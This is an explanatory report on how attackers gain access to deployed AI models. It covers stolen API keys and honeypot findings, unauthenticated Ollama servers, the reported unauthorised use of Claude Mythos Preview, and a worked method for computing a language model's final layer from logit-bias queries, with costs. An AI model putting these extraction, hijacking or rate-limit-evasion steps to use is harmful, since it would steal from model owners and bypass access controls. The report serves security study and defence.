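# How attackers gain access to deployed AI models: APIs, hardware and development environments

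## What counts as access to an AI model

An AI model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture, which is the plan for combining them. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful outputs, such as a plausible next word or the right name for a face. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture can run the model. Large models need chips, data and engineers that few organisations have, so most people use them as a service on someone else's computers.

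An attacker needs some access to a model to copy it or change what it does. That access may be an ordinary customer account, a phone with the model stored on it, a probe near a chip, or a password to the computers where a company keeps the model's weights. These kinds of access differ greatly in what they let an attacker learn and alter, and authors define the usual labels for them, such as "grey-box" and "physical access", differently.

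### The parts of a deployed model

A deployed model's weights are stored in one or more files. Serving software loads them into the memory of specialised chips, usually graphics processors, and handles requests from many customers together. Outside programs reach this software through an inference API, a network interface that accepts inputs, returns outputs, checks who is calling and records usage for billing. An application built on the API, such as a shop's chatbot, combines the user's question with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), adds any documents it has fetched, and sends the combined text to the model.

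*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of language models offered as services, divides these services into five layers: model supply, inference runtime, interface and metering, context assembly, and output. The form of deployment determines who controls each layer. With a public API, the provider runs everything up to the interface, and the customer sees only what the interface returns. In a product built on a model, users don't see even that interface. They type into a chat window or submit a photograph, and may not know which model the product uses. In a private deployment, common in finance, healthcare and government, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits.

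Resellers and gateways pass requests to an upstream model and state which model produced the answer, but the customer can't easily check. Doubt is reasonable even where no reseller is involved. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of nine companies serving Meta's openly released Llama models, in which 11 of 31 endpoints gave outputs that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights. Finally, the model may run on a device the customer holds, in which case the weights file leaves the developer's premises.

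### Tokens, hidden layers and logits

Much of what an attacker can learn through an API depends on how a language model produces its next word. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. The layers are called "hidden" because their outputs normally stay inside the machine. The last layer's output is the hidden state.

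Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the final step as a multiplication. A matrix **W**, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies the hidden state and yields one score per token, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose a toy model knows three tokens and has just read "a cup of". Its hidden state has two numbers, (2, 1).

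| Token | Row of **W** | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| milk | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | −1.41 |
| sand | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.09 | −2.41 |

The service picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. A customer who receives only the word "tea" learns little about the numbers behind it. A customer who also receives the log-probabilities can see that they are exactly 1 apart, as the logits are. Someone who could collect the raw logits for many different texts would notice that the logit for "sand" always equals twice the logit for "milk" minus the logit for "tea". This pattern reveals the width of the hidden layer, because it results from computing three logits from only two hidden numbers.

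Language models typically have hidden states with fewer numbers than their vocabularies have tokens. The first LLaMA models used hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this difference in size to compute the final layer of two OpenAI models for under $20.

The form in which an API returns its output therefore matters. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) separates raw logits, probabilities and "hard predictions", meaning the chosen answer alone, and notes that raw logits make it much easier to extract a model or train another on its outputs. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned every logit. Some services returned log-probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let customers set a logit bias, which the service adds to a chosen token's score before softmax.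 Together, these two features were enough for the attack, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after learning of it.

### Four techniques in MITRE's catalogue

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that it now has monthly releases. Its entries are grouped into tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are the means of achieving them. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists "AI Model Access" as a tactic separate from "Initial Access", the first foothold in a victim's systems. The separation is sensible because a paying customer has access to a model without breaking into anything.

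The model-access tactic has four techniques. The simplest is inference API access, where the attacker sends queries through the ordinary interface. Many applications rely on the same few models, so an attacker who finds a weakness through the API may also be able to exploit it in products built on the same model.

Access through an AI-enabled product or service is less direct than API access but can reveal more. In one of MITRE's case studies, researchers examined a Kaspersky antivirus product that extracts features from files on the user's machine and sends those features to a model in the cloud. By taking apart the local program, the researchers could learn which properties of a file the model uses, even though they could not see inside the model itself.

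Full model access means complete knowledge of the architecture, the parameters and the set of categories the model can output. Researchers at the company Skyld gained this level of access with Google Photos by recovering model files from the Android app, including encrypted files that the app must decrypt to use. An attacker with full access can test attacks offline, where the victim is unlikely to notice.

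The remaining technique, physical environment access, has a misleading name. MITRE uses it to mean access to the surroundings from which a model collects its data, such as the street in front of a camera or the room around a microphone. An attacker can change the model's input by altering those surroundings, for example with a printed sticker, without going near the machine that runs the model. In hardware security, "physical access" means access to that machine, such as being able to attach a probe to it, measure its power use or open its case. None of MITRE's four techniques covers this kind of access.

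Attackers can move from one kind of access to another. In a test of a commercial face-identification service, a team began with a valid API account and used queries to find out which people the model could identify. The team then trained a stand-in model on public data, used that model to design a visual pattern, and placed a printed copy in the physical environment, where it caused the misidentifications the team wanted.

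ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique as "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized", from lowest to highest. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines "Feasible" as shown to work in a research or academic setting. API access and product access are graded "Realized", while physical environment access and full model access are graded "Demonstrated". The grade for full model access is weak evidence about how often attackers steal model weights, because a public catalogue can include only disclosed cases.

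### Black box, white box and the disputed middle

An attacker with black-box access sees only a model's inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its weights and internal workings. Authors broadly agree on this distinction but differ on what else white-box access includes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which discusses outside testers, also includes the ability to fine-tune the model, meaning to train it further on a small set of examples.

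The term "grey-box" is much less settled. In NIST's usage, a grey-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. Charnock and colleagues apply the term to a tester who sees log-probabilities or some of the model's internal activity. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to a company that deploys another firm's model and has the logs, prompts and configuration, but not the weights. A customer who receives probabilities has black-box access under the definition in *Adapting in the Dark* but grey-box access under Charnock and colleagues' definition. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that an attack "needs only grey-box access" unless its author lists what the attacker has access to.

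### A ladder of access

A list of concrete positions avoids the difficulty. The rungs below run roughly from the easiest to obtain to the most consequential.

| Access | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Generated text | The input | Any customer or product user |
| Probabilities | Scores for some or all next tokens | The input, sometimes a logit bias | An API customer |
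| Fine-tuning | Answers of a customised version | That version's behaviour | A customer of a fine-tuning service |
| Observation of shared or nearby hardware | Timing, traffic, power use, radio emissions | Nothing directly | Another tenant, an eavesdropper, a person with a probe |
| Writing to memory | Often only the effects of a change | Bits of the loaded weights or other data | A program on the same machine |
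| Reading the weights | Every parameter | A private copy | A thief, a device owner, anyone if the weights are public |
| Writing to the weights or training pipeline | Depends on the position | The model that everyone uses | An insider, an intruder, a supplier |

These levels of access are only loosely ordered, and a higher level does not include the ones below it. An eavesdropper on a network may never see an answer in readable form. Yet Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which the lengths of encrypted data packets were enough to infer the topic of 55% of commercial assistants' responses. These were from other people's conversations, which no customer account gives access to.

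Observation can also reveal facts about the model. In the second half of 2024, according to the same survey, Gu and colleagues timed the responses of 17 commercial API providers. Eight of them cached earlier prompts to save work, and seven of those shared the cache between users, so a fast reply could reveal what another user had recently asked. The delays also revealed a design detail of one OpenAI model that did not appear in its outputs. The auditors were customers who timed the replies to their own queries, so they had both query access and observational access. Researchers closer to the hardware have recovered simple neural networks outright from radio emissions.

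### Reading and writing

The ladder combines read access, which lets an attacker learn something about a model, with write access, which lets the attacker change it. These are best treated separately because an attacker can have either without the other. A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's behaviour without seeing its weights, and someone who can disturb a memory cell may be able to alter a number they cannot read. Conversely, a stolen copy of the weights does not let the thief change the original model.

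In a test described by MITRE, researchers took models out of Android apps from Google's store, added a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger activates, in this case an object in front of the camera), and put the altered models back into the apps. The researchers could read and change every part of the models, but only in their own copies. To affect anyone else, they would have needed to get the altered apps onto victims' phones, which would take a separate attack on the software supply chain.

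The number of users a change affects matters as much as the ability to make it. NIST counts both public fine-tuning services and openly released weights as "model control", the ability to modify a model's parameters. Fine-tuning services often store a customer's changes in an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the base model unchanged for everyone else. Someone who downloads open weights has complete control, but only of their copy. Someone who can write to the developer's files or training data may affect every user.

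Read access is still worth guarding. NIST points out that an attacker who can see parameters, training data or source code, even without being able to modify them, can mount stronger attacks than one who cannot see them. Extracting a model is often a step towards another attack.

### Six kinds of adversary

Zhou and colleagues sort attackers by position and name six classes:

- The query-only user sends inputs and receives text, sometimes with log-probabilities.
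- The customisation user uploads examples to the provider's fine-tuning service.
- The content injector controls web pages, documents, e-mails or tool responses that will enter the model's input, and may have no account at all.
- The side-channel observer times a shared machine or watches encrypted traffic.
- The provider or intermediary sees every prompt and answer, and may read customers' data, substitute a cheaper model or overstate the bill.
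- The supply-chain attacker controls training data, stored models, adapters or the software that loads them.

The survey does not rank these classes by strength, and one person can belong to several. Eleven of the 25 types of attack that Zhou and colleagues tabulate need only the model's text answers. That count partly reflects what researchers can easily study and the survey's scope, which excludes general cloud and hardware security as well as attacks that require direct changes to open weights.

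Several attackers therefore don't fit the scheme well. Its side-channel class covers an observer who measures delays and packet sizes, which excludes a thief who holds a probe to a chip. Its provider class covers wrongs against the customer, which excludes an employee who steals the weights from the provider. An intruder with a stolen staff password fits the supply-chain class only partly, and a phone's owner who extracts a model from an app fits no class. Yet the employee, the intruder and the phone's owner can all obtain a complete model, whereas the API attack by Carlini and colleagues recovered a single layer.

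## Stolen keys, exposed servers and borrowed accounts

Most attackers begin with an interface that answers queries rather than with a whole model, and many reach that interface through someone else's account or machine.

### How an API decides who may query a model

A request to a commercial inference API carries a key, a long random string that the provider issued to an account. The provider's software looks up the account and checks that it has permission to use the requested model and is within its rate limit, a cap on requests or tokens per minute, and any spending limit. Some providers also refuse customers or network addresses in certain regions. If the request passes, the model generates a response and the provider bills the account.

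Each of these checks can fail. A key works for anyone who has a copy, because the software can't distinguish the owner from a thief. Permissions protect a model only if someone has set them narrowly. Rate limits usually apply per account, so a person with fifty accounts has fifty times the allowance (a later section covers the fraudulent accounts and proxy resellers used for mass copying). A region check based on network addresses fails if the customer sends requests through a relay in a permitted country.

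An attacker who uses someone else's credentials gets that account's permissions. The attacker can always see the model's answers and may also be able to see log-probabilities, fine-tune the model and access the account's stored files. The attacker can't copy the weights, which stay on the provider's computers. The exception is a self-hosted server that lets visitors copy its model files as well as query the model.

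### Keys used at the owner's expense

Security researchers call the theft of access to someone else's language model "LLMjacking". API keys leak when developers put them in configuration files for their programs to use, then accidentally publish those files with their source code or leave them where anyone can download them from a web server.

Thieves look for such files in bulk. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October 2026. In four weeks, the servers received 426,832 requests from 11,312 network addresses, 1,362 of which were used to search for configuration files, backups and cloud credentials.

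Lenhard describes a "relay market" that resells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk. Visitors to the decoy servers seemed to know that such access can be fake. Many sent a simple riddle about a farmer's sheep and changed the numbers each time, so that a canned reply would reveal a fake server. Others asked which model was really answering. Only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate anything, and roughly three quarters of all requests only gathered information about the server, such as which models it had or which software version it ran. Counts of "attacks" on model servers are therefore not very informative unless they separate these requests from attempts to use a model.

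Other attackers want the model for their own work. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports on an automated agent that the security company Symantec described in October 2026. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The agent's operators mistook it for a live model and sent it their complete working instructions, which told the model to scan for new targets, break into common web software, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The request also described about 74 tools the model could call, including one for controlling a network of infected machines.

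Here the stolen model plans the attack, and its owner pays for the computing. The operators stay anonymous and avoid the bans a provider would impose on their own accounts. The agent also had instructions to collect API keys from the systems it entered, which could give the operators access to more models.

Symantec's evidence shows much more about what the operators wanted than about what they achieved. The decoy recorded their instructions without carrying them out, so the captured data can't be used to count victims. Its total of more than 127,000 requests covers all visitors, most of whom were looking for models, trying stolen keys or probing for configuration files.

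Other researchers have caught similar tools. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes three operators who used the company's decoys as the model behind offensive software between March and May 2026. Two were running autonomous penetration-testing programs, which search a system for ways in. On 12 June, Sysdig (2026) observed another attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool.

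Short-lived keys limit what a thief can do with a copy. Suppose a stolen key allows $50 of use an hour. The loss can reach $36,000 if the owner notices only when the monthly bill arrives, about $1,200 if someone acts on a daily spending alert, and $50 if the key expires after an hour. The last figure assumes that the thief can't get a new key, but a thief who controls the machine that requests keys can. Unlike a hard cap, an alert doesn't stop the spending until someone acts on it.

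Per-model permissions limit what a thief can reach with a stolen key. A shop's chatbot that calls one cheap model doesn't need a key that can also reach the account's most capable model, fine-tuning service or stored files. A thief can still use a key with narrow permissions, but stealing it is worth less.

None of this helps if a company's own gateway, which holds the keys to its paid accounts, is left open to outsiders. Symantec lists gateways among the agent's targets, along with self-hosted models, test systems set up in a hurry and servers that connect models to tools. An outsider who can query an open gateway can spend the company's money without seeing a key, so replacing the key doesn't stop them.

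### Model servers with no login

Many people run openly released models on their own machines and decide for themselves who can send queries. Ollama, a popular free program for running these models, requires no login on its local API. By default it accepts connections only from the same machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet, as SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* explains.

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Ollama as public by default. This is wrong for a plain installation, but the mistake is understandable. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Ollama's own example for Docker, a system for packaging software, makes the server reachable from other machines.

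Cornelißen also reports a scan that the security company Rapid7 ran on 10 November 2026. Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, with Germany (1,306) ahead of China (1,130) and the United States (1,097). Its researchers read the list of models on each server and sent no prompts. When a stranger downloads a model to a server or creates one there, the name appears in that list. On 4,209 servers, or 54.8%, Rapid7 found names that it took as signs of outside activity:

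- 3,091 servers had marker names, some containing the server's own network address.
- 1,817 had models fetched from a bare network address instead of a recognised store.
- 1,190 listed commercial models such as GPT-4, which were probably small models under false names.
- 55 had names that encoded file paths, including paths to password files.

One server can appear in several of these groups. The markers are decent evidence that a stranger could write to the server, but they don't identify the stranger or show what else happened there. Rapid7 could not tell whether anyone had obtained the password files. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, the company also warned that exposure counts should leave out probable decoys. But intruders can delete their entries, so a server with no suspicious entries may still have been accessed.

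Most earlier counts of open Ollama servers are larger, mainly because researchers counted in different ways. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) draws on a scanner that continuously looks for servers that don't require a login. Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, an index of internet-connected machines. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) used a similar index, Shodan. SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys counted every distinct host they saw over 293 days.

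| Source | Period | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

These figures don't form a trend. In the SentinelLABS data, 36% of hosts appeared exactly once, while about 23,000 persistent hosts produced most of the activity. One machine may also be counted several times if its home internet connection changes address. Even results from the same search are hard to compare over time. The Shodan query that insecurestack ran had returned only 1,139 servers in September 2025, and part of the increase probably came from better indexing.

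AI products other than Ollama are also reachable from the internet. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found nearly 268,000 internet-facing systems running 44 AI-related products in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. Many of these are tools that connect models to company data, but Censys did not establish how many an attacker could exploit. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) covers a separate scan by Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% had a login at the level of the web connection, though some of the others may have had one inside the application.

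Open servers differ in what they let a visitor do. Hou and colleagues tested a sample of 384 Ollama servers without logging in. The function that lists models responded on 75% of them, text generation on 57%, and the "push" function, which uploads a model from the server to an outside store, on 54%.

LeakIX warns that strangers can use the push function to steal the weights of private fine-tuned models. It reports seeing such models on open servers but doesn't say how many. The 54% figure counts responses and doesn't measure how many models were stolen. Most of the files would also be of little value to a thief, because the most common models in the SentinelLABS data were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, which anyone can download. The risk is mainly to owners who have fine-tuned a public model on private data.

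An open server can also give access to a paid account. Cornelißen reports that 79% of the servers in the Rapid7 scan listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner has signed the server in to a paid account, strangers could use the subscription without exploiting a software flaw. Rapid7 did not test this, and a listed cloud model does not prove the server is signed in.

Visitors may also be able to change a model. In Lenhard's experiment, visitors from 342 addresses tried to tamper with model or administrator functions, and some tried to replace the decoy's model. A successful swap would let the attacker choose the answers sent to every connected program, including instructions to run tools on a developer's machine.

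Keeping a server off the public internet does not fully prevent such changes. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a weakness in one Windows set-up of Nvidia's NemoClaw software, which left an Ollama API without a login. A malicious web page could use DNS rebinding, a trick that switches a website's name to point at a local machine, to make the visitor's browser pass the attacker's requests to the model server. The attacker could then plant lasting instructions in the model's configuration, which would change how the model behaved for everyone who used it without altering its weights.

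A flaw in the server software can give an intruder more access than the API allows. LeakIX estimated that roughly 1,000 of the 12,269 servers it counted ran versions of Ollama with a flaw known as Probllama, which lets an outsider run code on the machine and read any file the server program can read. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34, but an old installation stays vulnerable until its owner updates it.

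The basic defence is to accept only local connections or to put the server behind a proxy that requires a login. Blocking unnecessary outgoing connections also helps, because it stops the server from fetching a stranger's model or sending its own to an unknown store. Cornelißen warns that a port the owner believes is blocked may still be open, because Docker routes traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall.

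Spending alerts are of little use here because a self-hosted model isn't billed per request. The owner would have to notice the load on the machine or read the request logs, which LeakIX says Ollama doesn't keep by default.

Users have asked Ollama's maintainers for a built-in login since October 2023. The maintainers have refused, arguing that people need different kinds of login and that a separate proxy can provide them. LeakIX replies that most users will never set up a proxy. It cites the database program MongoDB, which changed its open defaults after attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases in January 2017.

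Measurements by Hou and colleagues give LeakIX some support. About 80% of sampled Ollama servers responded to requests without a login, compared with 0.5% for Open WebUI, a web interface often installed alongside Ollama. The comparison is imperfect because some of the Open WebUI addresses may have exposed only a web page with no working API behind it, but the gap is so wide that default settings probably account for much of it.

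### Claude Mythos Preview and the vendor's environment

Providers also give outside companies access to models that the public can't use, and then depend on those companies to control their own staff and contractors.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the company gave access for defensive security work to named launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations.

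Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. The report relied on documents and one unnamed person. The Next Web adds that the group gave the reporters screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models, and someone working for one of Anthropic's contractors seemed to have helped.

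Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the contractor belonged to the group, and that the knowledge of Anthropic's naming habits came from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company whose breach a later section covers. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access.

Anthropic said in a statement that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. It did not confirm the guessed address, the contractor's role or the link to Mercor.

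Outside experts made stronger claims than reporters or the company did. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry of RunSafe Security repeated a claim that changing a model name had been enough to gain access. David Lindner of Contrast Security told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum had got in, China already had too. Lindner offered no evidence, and the claim is best read as a guess about how well states can spy.

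The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but how it got in is less certain. On a well-run API, guessing an address or model name should not give a caller access, because the service still checks whether the caller may use that model. If the guess did work, either the service failed to make that check or the contractor's credentials already carried permission for Mythos Preview. In the first case, the provider needs to enforce permissions for each model. In the second, the permission was too broad or the vendor let the wrong people use the credentials.

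The reports describe people using the model, but none describes them having its weights. Anthropic could therefore end their access by disabling the credentials, which would not stop someone running a stolen copy.

Restricting a model to selected organisations still leaves many people with access. Lindner thought that thousands probably had access across the approved companies. Suppose the number was 5,000 and each person had a 1-in-10,000 chance of sharing access improperly. The chance of at least one person doing so would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. Both inputs are invented, but the calculation shows why a provider can't rely on every user being trustworthy.

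An audit of a vendor can find shared passwords, accounts that outlived a project and staff who can reach models they don't need. It is much less likely to stop a current contractor with a valid login. To do that, the provider needs separate credentials for each person and logs that link every request to a person, so that it can spot unusual use and cut off one account without shutting out the whole vendor. Bloomberg reported that the group had been using Mythos Preview for two weeks when the story appeared. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which leaves open whether its own monitoring had detected anything before the journalists did.

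## Computing a model's parameters from its API answers

An account holder can use a model without having its weights, but the model computes each answer from those weights. With enough answers, an attacker can sometimes solve for the weights. This differs from training a copy on the model's outputs, which the next section covers.

### Solving for a small model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how few queries this can take. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an e-mail is spam. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant called the bias, and converts the total *t* into a probability:

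*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*t*))

Anyone who sees *p* can recover *t* by computing the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Each answer therefore gives the attacker one linear equation in the model's weights and bias. A model with *d* inputs has *d* weights and one bias, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to find them all.

Suppose the hidden weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is 0.5.

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | What the attacker works out |
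|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | The bias is 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | The first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | The second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The result depends on how precisely the service reports its probabilities. If it rounded them to one decimal place, the same three queries would give weights of about 1.8 and −0.8 and a bias of 0.4, and the attacker would need more queries to correct the error.

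Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average for models of this kind, which would have cost under $0.10 at Google's prices at the time. The number of queries depends only on how many inputs the model takes, so a larger or more expensive training set doesn't make a model harder to copy. On Amazon's service, one attack took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds and produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input tested. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts.

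The researchers also attacked a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. Its equations aren't linear, so they searched for parameters that fitted the answers, much like training a model. With 11,125 queries, their copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

The obvious defence, returning only the predicted label and not the scores, makes extraction more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Tramèr and colleagues still made copies that agreed with the original model on over 99% of inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Hiding the scores has had the same effect on extraction from language models.

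### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of a large language model, the matrix **W**, which turns a hidden state of *h* numbers into one logit per token. Nobody has published a way to solve for all of such a model's billions of parameters.

Assume for now that the attacker can see every logit. The attacker sends *n* different prompts and writes each list of logits as a column in a large table **Q**. Then

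**Q** = **W** · **H**

where the columns of **H** are the hidden states that the prompts produced. Each column of **Q** may have 100,000 entries, but it is a mixture of the same *h* columns of **W**. The rank of **Q**, meaning the number of columns that aren't mixtures of the others, therefore can't exceed *h*. As the attacker adds prompts, the rank rises until it reaches *h* and then stops. In the toy model with three tokens and two hidden numbers, any third list of logits would be a combination of the first two (provided those two were independent).

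Computers round their numbers, so no column is an exact mixture of the others. The attacker therefore uses singular value decomposition, a standard method that rewrites the table as **Q** = **U** · **Σ** · **V**ᵀ. The matrix **Σ** holds the singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each independent direction. Directions from the model have large values and directions from rounding have tiny ones, so a sharp drop marks the hidden width. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose width is 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. Of the six open models tested, the method was clearly off only for GPT-2 Small, where it gave 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues found that this model in effect uses only 757 dimensions.

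The decomposition also yields the final layer, **W**, up to multiplication by an unknown invertible *h* × *h* matrix **G**. The first *h* columns of **U** · **Σ** equal **W** · **G**. More queries can't remove **G**, because a model with final layer **W** · **G** and hidden states multiplied by the inverse of **G** would produce exactly the same logits.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, **W** has about 410 million entries, and **G** accounts for about 17 million unknowns. Language models of this width typically have around 7 billion parameters, so the layer contains roughly 6% of them. The attacker can't run the model with this layer alone, because the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden state are missing.

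### Getting logits from an API that hides them

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also accepted a logit bias. An attacker could use the bias to push any token into the top five and then subtract its effect:

*zᵢ* − *zᵣ* = *yᵢ* − *yᵣ* − *B*

Here *z* stands for the original logits, *y* for the log-probabilities the API returns, and *B* for the bias added to token *i*. Token *r* is a reference token that receives no bias.

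Suppose the toy model's logits for "tea", "milk" and "sand" are 2, 1 and 0, and the API returns only the top two log-probabilities. The attacker adds a bias of 10 to "sand". The API then returns about −0.0005 for "sand" and −8.0005 for "tea", a difference of 8. Subtracting the bias from this difference gives −2, so the original logit for "sand" is 2 below the one for "tea".

If the API returns five log-probabilities per answer, each query reveals four tokens' scores relative to the reference. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 queries per prompt. A model with a width of 4,096 requires at least 4,096 prompts, or about 102 million queries in total. An attacker who wants only the width can use slightly more than 4,096 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, which cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 24.

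Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They extracted the full layer from two of them and estimated the cost of doing the same for the other three.

| Model | Hidden width | Cost to find the width | Cost to extract the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
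| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the researchers not to publish the last two.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reported the same weakness and did publish a figure for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores in February 2024 for under $1,000. The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650, but they put the true width at 4,096, reasoning that widths are usually powers of two and that faulty answers could only have pushed the measurement up. This reasoning is plausible, but the 4,096 figure is an informed guess rather than a measurement.

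Carlini and colleagues proposed defences, whereas Finlayson and colleagues wanted providers to consider leaving the interface open so that customers could check what they were buying. The combinations of logits that a model can produce act as its signature. If the logits change but the signature doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. If the signature changes too, the provider has changed the final layer, perhaps by fine-tuning the whole model. A customer could use the same test to detect a reseller that substitutes another model.

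Neither team showed that an attacker could do much harm with the final layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. The provider's clearest loss is commercial, since competitors can roughly estimate the model's size from its width.

### How much each restriction helps

Removing log-probabilities doesn't stop the attack if the API still accepts a logit bias. An attacker can raise the bias on "sand" until the model picks it over "tea". In the toy model this happens at a bias of 2, which is the gap between the two logits. The attacker can find this gap to within 0.001 in 17 queries by starting with a range of 0 to 100 and halving it with each query.

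Finlayson and colleagues estimated what different interfaces would cost an attacker, using a model with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096.

| What the API offers | Queries for one prompt's full scores | Cost for the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit bias and five log-probabilities | 25,000 | $512 |
| The same, with answers that vary between four versions | 133,000 | $2,724 |
| Logit bias and the chosen token only | 800,000 | $16,384 |

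The last row is a rough estimate that assumes eight queries per token. Searching for one token at a time at the stated precision would take about 27, but Carlini and colleagues found a way to search for many tokens at once that needed only 3.7. The method that used log-probabilities needed 0.25, so hiding them means the attack needs about 15 times as many queries.

Removing the logit bias is much more effective. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover the full scores without it. But developers use logit bias to block unwanted words and make a model follow a fixed format. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses and still prevent their attack. A provider could also refuse requests that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, which would leave only the slower attack.

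Other defences have clearer drawbacks. Adding noise to the logits makes the answers less useful. Limiting biased queries per prompt fails if an attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, unless the provider tracks prompts across all customers. Providers could also build models whose final layer has no such bottleneck, but they would have to train a new model.

When OpenAI changed its API in response to the attack, Finlayson and colleagues thought the company was relying on the cost of the remaining route to deter attackers. That route may have stayed open for some time. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a paper on recovering hidden prompts, describes OpenAI's API as offering a logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token, which together are enough to find any token's log-probability by binary search.

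### Exact copies of small networks

Other research recovers every layer, but only in much smaller networks. Most of this work targets networks with ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each neuron is therefore on for some inputs and off for others. As the input changes steadily, the output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches on or off, which makes the rate jump.

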